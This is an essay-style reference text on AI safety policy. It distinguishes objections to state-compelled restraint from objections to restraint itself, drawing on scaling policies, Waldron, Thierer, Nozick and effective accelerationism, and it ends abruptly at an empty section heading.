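# Libertarian Objections to Coercion and Accelerationist Objections to Restraint in AI Safety Policy

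## Two objections to AI safety policy and how to tell them apart

AI safety policy covers the laws, company rules and informal agreements through which governments and developers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it involves restraint, which means that a company, a group of companies or a government delays, limits or gives up the development or release of a model because the model might be dangerous. Some critics object only when the state forces a developer to hold back. Others object to restraint itself. The two objections often appear in the same essay and are easy to confuse, but when a company decides to wait without being forced, only the second group would say it is making a mistake.

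### What a scaling policy is

A scaling policy, which many writers call a frontier safety framework, is a developer's published rules saying which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. Its main component is the if-then commitment, whose general form *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes from Holden Karnofsky, an analyst of AI risk: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, the company commits to maintaining filters that block dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and security against theft. Developers commonly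 test a model before they add safeguards and then judge how much risk remains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023, though no law required it to. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The original text included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. Other developers followed, and by November 2025 at least twelve had published or announced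 a framework, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do, but Anthropic (2026) still called the policy a voluntary framework on its website in December 2026.

### Who may decide, and what ought to be decided

The anti-coercion objection is that the state may not, or should not, compel developers. It does not apply to voluntary restraint. "May not" is a claim about rights, that a government wrongs a firm by penalising it for building or releasing something that has harmed nobody. "Should not" is a claim about results, that officials know too little to set good rules, or that large firms will shape the rules to burden smaller rivals (regulatory capture). Critics shift between the two claims, but a critic who makes only the claim about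 results could in principle come to accept a well-designed law. A prominent version of the objection in AI policy is Adam Thierer's doctrine of permissionless innovation, under which new technology is lawful by default and those who would restrict it bear the burden of proof.

The anti-restraint objection is that slowing or limiting AI is itself wrong or harmful, whoever decides it. People who hold this view argue that delay means later medical treatments, lost growth, and losing the lead to another country. A three-month delay makes patients wait just as long whether a legislator or a chief executive ordered it. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is a well-known statement of this view.

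The anti-coercion objection concerns who may decide, and the anti-restraint objection concerns what they should decide. These questions are independent, so a person can hold one objection, both or neither. The objections are hard to tell apart because most of the public argument has been about bills. A bill that orders developers to wait both compels and restrains them, so both kinds of critic oppose it, and a critic's opposition is very weak evidence of which objection they hold.

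### The right to do wrong

A person can condemn a choice and still think that nobody is entitled to interfere with it. Moral philosophers call this a "right to do wrong." In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked how an act can be wrong when the person doing it has a right to do it. His examples, as listed in Wright's *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (2009), include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, a campaign worker who manipulates simple-minded voters and a man who is rude in a railway car.

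This seems contradictory only because "right" has two meanings. A liberty to do something is the absence of a duty not to do it. A claim-right is a duty that other people owe, in this case a duty not to interfere. Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes on Waldron's article, uses this distinction to resolve the puzzle. The lottery winner may have no moral liberty to keep every dollar but still have a claim that nobody seize the money. Ori Herstein's *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* defines a right to do wrong as a right against the enforcement of one's own duty.

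Waldron believes in a right to do wrong because rights protect whole ranges of choice. On Wright's reading, Waldron justifies a general right, such as free expression, by the importance of that sort of choice to a person's integrity and self-definition, and then derives the protection of each particular act from the general right. Some bad acts inevitably fall inside the range. Wright objects that if the right exists to protect autonomy, this argument doesn't explain why we shouldn't judge each act separately and interfere when it doesn't serve autonomy. Wright answers that the people who would interfere are fallible and biased, so a general rule against interfering does better over time than case-by-case judgment. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, goes further and denies that autonomy needs any right to do wrong, since people can form their characters by choosing among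 permissible acts that differ in moral worth. An outline of Waldron's article from Pomona College distinguishes the claim that there can be a right to do wrong from the stronger claim that there must be one. The AI case needs only the weaker claim, so this dispute can stay open here.

A critic can say without contradiction that Anthropic has every right to hold back a finished model for three months and that doing so is foolish. The same critic can also say that a rival has the right to rush a model's release but is reckless to do so.

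Waldron's argument from self-definition, however, concerns people, and a corporation probably has no character to form, so the owners' rights or Wright's point about fallible interveners would be a better defense of firms' choices. The protection is also limited. A student in the Pomona College notes objects that Waldron has shown a right against only some kinds of interference, since a speaker may have a right not to be bludgeoned but no right not to be heckled. Likewise, a firm that waits can claim protection from fines but not from ridicule, lost customers or faster competitors.

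A company's right to withhold a product is also easier to defend than its right to release one. Wright's example of protected wrongdoing is racist speech that violates nobody's rights. Withholding a product rarely violates anyone's rights either, but releasing a dangerous model may impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Advocates of safety laws will say that the right to do wrong therefore doesn't cover such a release.

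### The source test and the direction test

Two questions help sort a critic's objection. Both were devised for this reference, and critics in the debate don't use these names for them.

The source test keeps the restraint fixed and changes who imposes it. A critic who no longer objects when a firm chooses the restraint for itself was objecting to coercion, while one who still objects is objecting to the restraint.

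In the direction test, the state compels a developer to drop a restraint instead of adopting one. A critic who opposes compulsion on principle should still object, but a critic concerned only about delay has no reason to and may well approve.

A firm could impose on itself a 90-day wait between completing a new model and releasing it. In a similar case, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Several firms could also agree on the 90 days among themselves, which raises a question of antitrust law but involves no order from the state. Alternatively, the government could order the wait. According to The Next Web's *Trump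 quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an early draft of a 2026 order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, while the version President Trump signed asks companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release. Finally, the government could forbid the wait and penalise a firm that holds back a finished model.

| Who decides about the 90 days | Critic of compulsion only | Critic of restraint only | Critic of both | Critic of neither |
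|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm chooses the wait | Accepts | Objects | Objects | Accepts |
| Several firms freely agree on it | Accepts | Objects | Objects | Accepts |
| The law orders it | Objects | Objects | Objects | Accepts |
| The government forbids it | Objects | Accepts | Objects | May object, out of support for the wait |

All three kinds of critic give the same answer when the law orders the wait, so it is hard to tell them apart from fights over bills. A supporter of safety laws may oppose a ban on waiting (the bottom row) simply because the wait seems wise. Opposing the ban is therefore evidence of a principle about coercion only when the same person also objected to the law that ordered the wait.

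The tests have limits. In practice, changing the source of a restraint also changes the restraint, because a law binds every developer and a firm's own decision binds only that firm. Someone could consistently oppose a 90-day wait by one firm, because it hands the lead to careless rivals, and support the same wait for everyone. That person is not making the anti-restraint objection, since their objection disappears once the rivals must wait too. The tests are also hard to apply to the many critics who write only about legislation, since a critic who has never mentioned voluntary waiting may not approve of it.

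### Four positions

Two yes-or-no questions give four positions. Because "state compulsion" in the grid means compulsion in either direction, we need the direction test to determine a critic's row. The source test determines the column.

| | Does not oppose voluntary restraint | Opposes voluntary restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes state compulsion | Let each firm decide, and respect a decision to wait | Firms should press ahead, but nobody may force them to |
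| Does not oppose state compulsion | Waiting can be wise, and the law may require it | Firms should not wait on their own, and the state may step in |

People who would let each firm decide object only to coercion. They may admire a scaling policy, be indifferent to it, or think it a poor business decision that the owners are free to make, but they will not accept a regulator making it mandatory.

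People hold both objections if they want firms to press ahead but would not force anyone to. Waldron's puzzle describes this position, which is also a case of toleration in the philosophers' sense. Cohen (2013) points out in *Toleration* that toleration requires both disapproval and a principled reason for not interfering, so someone who holds off out of laziness or fear is not tolerating anything. A critic who leaves cautious firms alone only for lack of power to stop them therefore does not belong in this group.

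Most supporters of safety laws raise neither objection. They disagree a good deal about which laws to pass, and some think company promises are nearly worthless. But doubting that a company will keep a promise is different from opposing what it promised to do.

The remaining cell, where a person opposes voluntary restraint and accepts state compulsion, contains two groups with opposite aims. Some want the state to speed AI up and would let it override a firm that hesitates. They hold the anti-restraint objection without the anti-coercion one. Others think it is dangerous for one developer to pause alone and want a law that slows every developer at once. The source test can distinguish these groups, even though the grid puts them together.

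Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sorts the debate differently in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). Toner thinks critics are wrong to call safety advocates anti-technology or averse to all risk, since many of those advocates are early adopters who like long-shot bets. She prefers a contrast from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, between dynamism, which favours open-ended experiment and competition, and stasis, which favours stability and central control. On this view, licences for training frontier models count as stasis, and so do efforts to keep the number of leading AI projects small. Toner's contrast overlaps more with the anti-coercion objection than with the anti-restraint one. Postrel's dynamist rules, among other things, let people act on their own knowledge and make credible, enforceable commitments, and a firm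 that publishes a scaling policy and keeps to it does both. But the overlap is partial, because a handful of companies could centralise control of AI without the state's help.

### Complaints that go with either objection

Three further complaints recur in arguments about scaling policies. None of them shows by itself which objection a critic holds.

One objection to restraint is that it is futile because rivals will continue. Anthropic makes a form of this argument in its own policy, which says that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore commits to delay only under certain conditions, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model,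 though it adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) answers the more sweeping version of the objection by arguing that recruits and customers reward a careful company and that competitors then copy it, a process Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The strength of this effect is hard to judge from outside, since the essay's main evidence is Amodei's own experience of hiring. Critics of restraint conclude that no developer should wait if rivals will continue, but supporters of regulation use the same premise to argue that all developers should be required to wait.

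Another complaint is that the restraint is insincere, either because the policy is advertising or because the company will drop it when it becomes expensive. There is some evidence for this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an argument by Schuett that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. A study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. But this complaint is about the company's honesty, not whether real restraint would be good, and people who want binding rules make it at least as readily as people who want no rules.

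The last complaint is that voluntary restraint prepares the way for law, as it often has. GovAI reports that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This was foreseen by Karnofsky, who argued that voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for regulation, and Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Opponents of state compulsion therefore have a reason to be wary even of voluntary commitments. One can test whether they object to anything besides compulsion by asking if they would still be wary were no law ever able to follow. If they would not, their complaint is an anti-coercion objection raised before any law exists.

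### When "voluntary" is a matter of degree

Restraint is strictly voluntary when a company adopts it without a legal duty or an official threat. Anyone can look up whether a law exists, but it is harder to tell whether officials made a threat, because they seldom need to state one outright.

In July 2023, leading AI companies made safety commitments to the White House. The document containing them also said that the Biden administration was developing an executive order and intended to pursue legislation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies had no legal duty, but they could expect one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, is similar. The one-page pact calls for layers of auditing, including outside evaluators.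 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", and that the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

Whether a company's restraint is voluntary in such cases depends on what would happen if it refused. If nothing would happen, the restraint is fully voluntary, even if officials encouraged it. If refusing would bring a statute sooner or lose the company government contracts, the state has supplied part of the motive, and an opponent of compulsion can reasonably object to that part while accepting the rest. Often only the company knows how much the pressure mattered, and a company that signed under pressure has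 reasons to say it signed freely.

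## Permissionless innovation: an objection to state compulsion

Under Adam Thierer's doctrine of permissionless innovation, new technology is lawful by default. Thierer, an American analyst, developed the idea at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and later worked at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) is mostly about drones, driverless cars and internet services, but his later work applies the same default to advanced AI.

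### The doctrine step by step

Thierer begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which officials may hold a technology back until its developers prove it harmless. Thierer wants new technologies to be allowed by default, unless there is a compelling case against a particular one. He presents this default as a starting point for debate, not an absolute rule, and accepts that a few technologies call for restrictions in advance.

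The default settles who has to prove what. Whoever wants a restriction must show, through a benefit-cost analysis that includes the option of doing nothing, that it is worth the experiments it would prevent. Thierer thinks people underrate that price because nobody misses a product that nobody built. One of his examples is Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone company whose American lawyers asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telecom rules didn't apply to it. The commission agreed, but took 18 months. Skype's foreign founders had gone ahead without asking and gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually shut down. (One failed company can't show how much of the failure came from the wait.)

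The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, as it is for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Most models will go ahead if critics must show that they are dangerous, but far fewer will if developers must show that they are safe. Thierer puts the burden on critics because he thinks people learn by trial and error and can correct their mistakes. That is a good reason to tolerate a badly designed phone app, but a much weaker reason to tolerate an error that nobody could undo.

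Thierer allows that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he cites the restrictions on uranium and bazookas. It is unclear whether frontier AI meets these conditions. A model that helped someone make a pathogen could cause tangible, irreversible and catastrophic harm, but people dispute how likely that is and how soon it could happen. Thierer gives no rule for a harm that meets only three of the five conditions. He also requires benefit-cost analysis, under which an improbable harm can still count heavily if it is severe enough. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths, which could justify a long delay, yet someone who insists on high probability would dismiss the same risk. Two people could therefore both follow Thierer and disagree about whether the law should require safety tests.

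For everything else, Thierer prefers remedies that work after the fact. He would start with education, social pressure and industry self-regulation, then turn to the courts. Under tort law, a firm can sell a risky product without asking permission but must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. He would also rely on contract law and on the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish unfair or deceptive practices. He thinks any new technology law should expire within 18 months to two years unless legislators renew it.

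The contract remedy could extend to scaling policies. Thierer writes that when companies make promises to the public about new products, they "can and should be held to them." The doctrine would therefore allow the state to penalise a developer that published a scaling policy and secretly ignored it, since the state would be enforcing the firm's own promise rather than a regulator's rule. A firm that openly rewrites its policy, as Anthropic has done, would be much harder to charge with deception.

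Liability is limited because a court can collect only what the firm owns, and only if someone survives to sue. Thierer's own support for it also has limits. His book opposes making online platforms liable for what their users do. He later criticised Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill partly because its "open-ended liability provisions" would invite a wave of lawsuits, in a passage that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes. These positions are consistent with his support for liability, because he wants judges to extend old common-law rules case by case, whereas a statute can create new grounds for suing all at once. But anyone who offers liability as a substitute for safety rules should say how much of it they would accept.

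### Two reasons for the same default

People can object to state compulsion on grounds of rights or results. Those who argue from rights hold that force against peaceful people is wrong, and they count a fine as force because the state will eventually seize the property of anyone who refuses to pay. Those who argue from results hold that officials predict a technology's effects badly, and that their rules then prevent the experiments that would have exposed the mistake.

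Thierer argues mainly from results. He compares the United States, which let internet firms experiment, with the European Union, which restricted how they could collect data. By 2015, Apple, Google and Facebook were each worth more than all of Europe's billion-dollar technology start-ups combined. The comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation, and Thierer also blames a European fear of business failure.

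He does appeal to freedom for its own sake, and this reinforces his policy, but the policy rests on results. He insists that individuals are autonomous and may make choices that others think unwise, and near the end he quotes the writer Clay Shirky, who holds that freedom is the right thing to want whatever the net value. His exceptions to permissionless innovation, however, depend on benefit-cost analysis, and someone who thought it simply wrong to coerce peaceful firms would not permit it whenever the benefits exceeded the costs.

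The two reasons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a law requiring safety tests worked well, cost little and prevented serious accidents. A critic who cares about results should support it, while a believer in rights would still object if the firms were endangering nobody. If a model would bring enormous benefits but expose bystanders to a serious risk, the critic who cares about results might allow it, but the believer in rights might not, because the bystanders have rights too. The rights argument can therefore justify stricter limits on dangerous developers, even though it sounds more hostile to regulation.

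### What Thierer thinks of a firm that waits

The source test from the previous section keeps a restraint fixed and changes who imposes it. Thierer nearly runs this test. After criticizing the precautionary principle for a chapter, he explains that he means precaution that governments mandate and enforce. He writes that precautionary steps "may be far more wise when undertaken in a more decentralized manner," and he includes businesses among those who might take them.

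Thierer calls it sensible for officials to recommend that manufacturers of internet-connected household devices build in privacy and security from the start, but adds that "those best practices should not be mandated." He objects to these practices only when the state requires them. He also warns against turning every wise ethical principle or industry custom into law. Winter and Bullock read him similarly in *Radical Optionality*, describing a role for government limited to enforcing existing law and helping industry regulate itself.

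Thierer bases the distinction on results. A measure that suits one household or company may suit others badly, so it does less damage when it applies only to those who chose it. If one developer waits needlessly, its rivals carry on and everyone can compare the outcomes, but a mistaken law stops them all. This defence is weaker when every leading developer agrees to wait, because none of them carries on to provide a comparison. Such an agreement also raises antitrust questions, which a later section discusses.

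In other passages, Thierer comes closer to objecting to restraint itself. He calls innovation policy "a question of values and attitudes" and traces resistance to new technology to pessimism, nostalgia, loss aversion and dwelling on worst cases. A table in the book contrasts "Stability/safety first" with "Spontaneity first", and he clearly prefers spontaneity. He repeats the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's warning that people who must know how everything will turn out can do nothing at all, which applies to a cautious chief executive as much as to a regulator. He praises privacy by design but suspects that fixing problems as they arise after release may matter more.

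Some policymakers in the United States and Britain now treat precaution as little better than luddism, according to Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, which introduces a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir. Thierer is more careful in places. He tells his own side to avoid a "just-get-over-it" attitude to the downsides of technological change, and accepts that human cloning and genetic modification call for more prudence than most inventions.

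His AI writing is mixed in the same way. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls demands for AI "safety by design" sensible and favours soft law, meaning informal norms and voluntary agreements. He accepts that precautionary rules may suit particular uses, such as pervasive police facial recognition. But he calls bans and "pauses" futile because nations won't give up capabilities that their adversaries are building. He discusses, among other proposals, a March 2023 open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and he makes little of the difference between a voluntary pause and one imposed by governments. He adds that sweeping responses to AI risk could create other existential risks by depriving society of technologies that would reduce other dangers. Society would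 lose the same technologies if developers chose to stop.

Thierer does support one kind of pause. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), he proposed that Congress suspend new AI regulation for a "learning period". The suspension would bind lawmakers and leave developers free to move quickly or wait, so someone who objects only to coercion could support it.

On balance, Thierer belongs with the critics of compulsion. He never condemns a firm for choosing to wait, and he endorses some voluntary precaution. But this evidence is limited, because he published the book seven years before the first scaling policy. The voluntary measures he praises are design standards, warnings and codes of conduct, none of which involves keeping a finished product off the market for months. A later section covers his comments on the September 2026 call to slow frontier AI, which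 is much closer to that kind of delay.

### When the builder is the aggressor

The argument so far assumes that a developer who builds a powerful model is acting peacefully. Some libertarians deny this. They argue that if the model might kill people who never agreed to the risk, the developer is the one using force, and the people who stop the developer are defending themselves.

The philosopher Robert Nozick examined the general problem of risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins from strong individual rights and defends only a minimal state, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Risk is hard to fit into such a theory. If any chance of violating someone's rights counts as a violation, people can do almost nothing, since even careful driving endangers pedestrians. The theory could instead count only chances above some threshold, but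 Nozick doubts that the natural-rights tradition can supply a principled way to set it.

Nozick considers three ways of treating a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it if the actor compensates anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone who bears the risk. The second policy resembles Thierer's reliance on the courts. Nozick objects that payment after the fact isn't always enough, because some acts frighten people so much that even those who are never hurt suffer from the fear.

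Forbidding a merely risky act can also wrong the person who wanted to do it. Nozick thinks people who bar an epileptic from driving should compensate the driver, because driving is an ordinary part of life and losing it is a serious disadvantage, but that they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others. He treats unusually dangerous manufacturing processes the same way as the roulette, since few people's ordinary lives depend on them. Nozick wasn't writing about AI, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so training them looks more like the manufacturing case than like driving. If it were dangerous enough, a minimal state could forbid it and perhaps owe the developers nothing.

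A more recent idea, apocalypse insurance, applies the same reasoning to AI through prices. It starts from an ordinary libertarian answer to pollution. A factory owner whose lead dust poisons the child next door should pay for the damage, and if the bill is high enough, the owner will switch to a cleaner metal. People buy liability insurance because they could cause more damage than they can pay for. If a hundred people each run a 1 per cent risk of causing damage worth ten times their wealth, they should expect about one accident among them, which they can cover if each contributes a tenth of their wealth. Without insurance, risk-takers keep the gains and leave the losses to others, which supporters of the idea regard as a kind of theft.

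Ordinary insurance doesn't work for human extinction, because an insurer would sell the policy very cheaply if nobody would be left to make a claim. Under apocalypse insurance, the developer instead pays everyone it puts at risk in advance, in exchange for their consent. An airline might owe a tiny sum to the people under its flight paths, but an AI developer could owe far more. If each of eight billion people would accept $1,000 to bear a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the developer would owe $8 trillion, before counting future generations. It could borrow against its expected profits to pay this, but would have to stop if it couldn't raise the money.

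Someone can support this idea without liking government. The ideal means of enforcement might be a private agreement not to trade with anyone who imposes risks without paying for them. No institution can run such a scheme today, so a supporter may turn to a state-enforced shutdown as a last resort.

The most serious reply is that somebody would have to choose the premium, because insurers usually estimate risk from past losses and human extinction has never happened. If officials chose it, they could impose a ban by setting a premium nobody can afford, and Thierer wants to deny them that power. Supporters can answer that charging nothing is also a choice, and that it assumes either that the risk is zero or that its victims have no claim. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but a court would still have no way to decide what to charge.

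Developers can also argue that if AI cures diseases, the people at risk may each receive health benefits worth more than $1,000, and that blocking it would leave them exposed to dangers it could have removed. A believer in rights will reply that a surgeon may not operate on unwilling patients just because the operation would probably help them. But a rule requiring everyone's consent would let one person stop the whole industry, and some people would refuse at any price.

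Another reply depends on the difference between misuse and accidents. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the terrorist is the attacker, and libertarians don't usually hold a toolmaker responsible for a customer's crimes. This reply is weaker when the developer knew the model would give such customers a large advantage, and it doesn't apply when the danger comes from the model acting on its own.

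Libertarians who accept the case for restraint still object to coercion, but they have concluded that the developer used force first. They believe a firm has a duty to other people to hold back a sufficiently dangerous model. Their disagreement with Thierer is then largely about how big the risk is and whether courts could deal with the harm afterwards.

### Dynamism, stasis and a different dividing line

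Thierer's book and Helen Toner's 2025 essay both use Virginia Postrel's contrast between dynamism and stasis. Toner read Postrel on Thierer's recommendation. Thierer uses the contrast against regulators, arguing that conservatives who want to restore the past and technocrats who want to plan the future both want to control where technology goes. Toner uses it to criticise some AI safety proposals while still sharing the concern behind them.

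Toner's harshest example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which imagines an invention that would destroy civilisation and suggests that surviving it could require constant surveillance of everyone. She also objects to the habit of planning for a single end state that would count as victory. But she thinks advanced AI threatens dynamism too. An economy in which AI systems invented and traded while humans were dead or powerless would not be dynamic in any sense she cares about, and neither would a world in which a few people used AI to seize lasting control. She thinks transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent audits are among the measures that fit a dynamist outlook.

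That list shows why her distinction differs from the one between coercion and restraint. A law that made developers publish their safety tests could be dynamist, since it would help outsiders to criticise and compete, but a strict opponent of coercion would still reject it as compulsion. Conversely, companies could centralise control of AI by free agreement, which would be stasis without compulsion.

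A firm that voluntarily holds back is harder to classify, because the contrast between precautionary and permissionless approaches combines an attitude to risk with a view about who decides. In Thierer's table, a cautious developer in a free market falls in the precautionary column for putting safety first and in the permissionless column for deciding without central control. Postrel's account of tolerance supports leaving such a firm alone, because its scaling policy is an experiment and, in a passage Thierer quotes, she asks people not to limit their neighbours' experiments just because they dislike them.

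### Dean Ball's classical liberalism

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration who wrote its AI Action Plan, holds a strong presumption against state coercion. He describes himself as a classical liberal, someone who wants a limited state and wide individual freedom, and has said that he opposes almost all AI regulation. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes him calling the state "a kind of tragic necessity", which people must tolerate because no civilisation they can conceive of could exist without it.

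Ball thinks the state is necessary and accepts some compulsion. In 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had held a similar post under President Biden, argued in the *New York Times* for "appropriate guardrails", especially against catastrophic risk. According to Compact, many of his former allies in the accelerationist movement then denounced him as a turncoat. Their anger shows that the alliance had hidden a disagreement, but it is unclear whether they objected to any slowing of AI or only to government involvement in it.

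Ball's politics also make him wary of acceleration. He says the classical liberal in him is intrigued by the possibility that AI might one day take over core functions of the state, while the conservative in him fears any top-down project to remake the world, including a libertarian one. Compact argued that leaving AI companies alone may itself amount to such a project if they succeed in building what some of them describe. Ball replied that he doesn't expect AI to produce a single world authority. He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks turned out well although much of it was "done to people rather than by them." He added that a reasonable person at the time would not have been crazy to oppose it.

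None of this commits him to thinking that companies should hurry. He also criticized the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its usage limits (covered in a later section). That criticism is better evidence of his principles than his opposition to safety bills, because in the Pentagon case the government was trying to remove a restraint.

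## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto: an objection to restraint itself

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose members want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Unlike Thierer, accelerationists often criticize a firm for choosing to wait. In 2022 the movement's founders used physics to argue for speed, and a year later the investor Marc Andreessen argued for it on the grounds that AI could save lives.

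### From thermodynamics to acceleration

Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set out the movement's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who founded the chip company Extropic. In a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast, Verdon recalled writing the principles during his last two weeks of holiday before starting the company. He said the name "effective accelerationism" was a response to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety researchers.

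The notes begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea about matter driven by a steady source of energy, such as sunlight. Some arrangements of the matter absorb the energy and release it as heat better than others. Releasing heat is hard to undo, so matter that falls into one of these better arrangements tends to stay there, and over time it can look adapted to its energy source. Jezos and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do work).

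They then apply the idea at larger scales. In their account, life replicates because more copies use more energy, and intelligence helps living things find resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources in the same way. Capitalism is a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation, and artificial intelligence is the next step.

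The physics doesn't support all of this. The result that Jezos and Bayeslord cite, a fluctuation theorem, compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is a constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to reverse. But the most likely future isn't necessarily the one that produces the most entropy, because futures also differ in how easily matter can reach them. A dry forest would release a lot of energy by burning, but it can stand for decades if nothing sets it alight.

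Their case against central control comes from genetics. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies among its members, since selection has no effect when everyone is the same. Jezos and Bayeslord want markets to keep trying many things for the same reason. They think that regulators' models are too simple for a chaotic economy, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can ruin the whole system. Like Thierer's, these objections to state compulsion concern its results.

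This part of the notes could be consistent with a cautious firm, and perhaps even support one, because a developer that waits while its rivals hurry adds variety to the industry.

But Jezos and Bayeslord want speed as well as variety. They say one goal of e/acc is to help the adaptive process accelerate, and they want followers to obey the "will of the universe", a trend towards larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy. A company's board can slow that trend as easily as a legislature can. They also don't treat human survival as a reason to slow down, since e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They write that trying to hold civilisation in its present state is "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

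### From physics to duty

Even if the universe favours civilisations that use more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help it. The philosopher David Hume complained about writers who move from what is the case to what people should do without explaining the step, and the phrase "will of the universe" skips that step. One reader replied under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor then explains how nutrients circulate. The tumour also fits the theory, because it is very good at capturing energy and copying itself. The doctor's science could all be correct and the advice would still be terrible.

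The claim that acceleration is inevitable is also a problem for the objection to restraint. If physics guarantees acceleration, a firm that waits three months wastes its time but can't do much damage. If waiting can do serious damage, the outcome depends on what people choose, and they need a reason to choose speed.

Verdon answers that progress will continue without anyone who opts out. He told Manifold that his message had always been to "accelerate or die", because organisms, companies and cultures that stop adapting lose to those that continue. This is a better argument than appealing to the will of the universe, because it gives practical advice based on something most people want, which is for their descendants or ideas to last. But it supports speed only when speed helps those descendants or ideas last, and a developer that releases a catastrophic model may not survive it.

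Hsu suggested that safety advocates would accept as much variance as possible once the risk of disaster for humans was minimised. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because suppressing extreme outcomes also suppresses breakthroughs. He has a point, since a rule strict enough to stop every dangerous model would also stop some very useful ones. But people often reduce the risk of ruin and keep most of the gains. Verdon compares accelerationists to investors, who grow rich by staying in the market, but sensible investors don't stake everything on each trade, because someone who takes a 1 per cent risk of ruin 100 times has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it.

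Verdon also rejects happiness as the measure of good. He would replace it with persistence, and judge a civilisation's progress by how much energy it captures. On his view, pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will survive, so morality should aim at survival itself. He compares critics who find this too indifferent to humans to the people who scolded Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. But astronomers could check Galileo's claim with a telescope, and there is no similar way to check whether lasting longer matters more than being happy. Evolution may well explain why pain exists, but it would explain the wish to persist equally well, so it gives no reason to trust one over the other.

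Physics alone therefore can't show that a firm does wrong by waiting. An accelerationist also needs a premise about what is valuable. Andreessen offers the premise that saving lives is good, which nearly everybody accepts.

### Andreessen's case for speed

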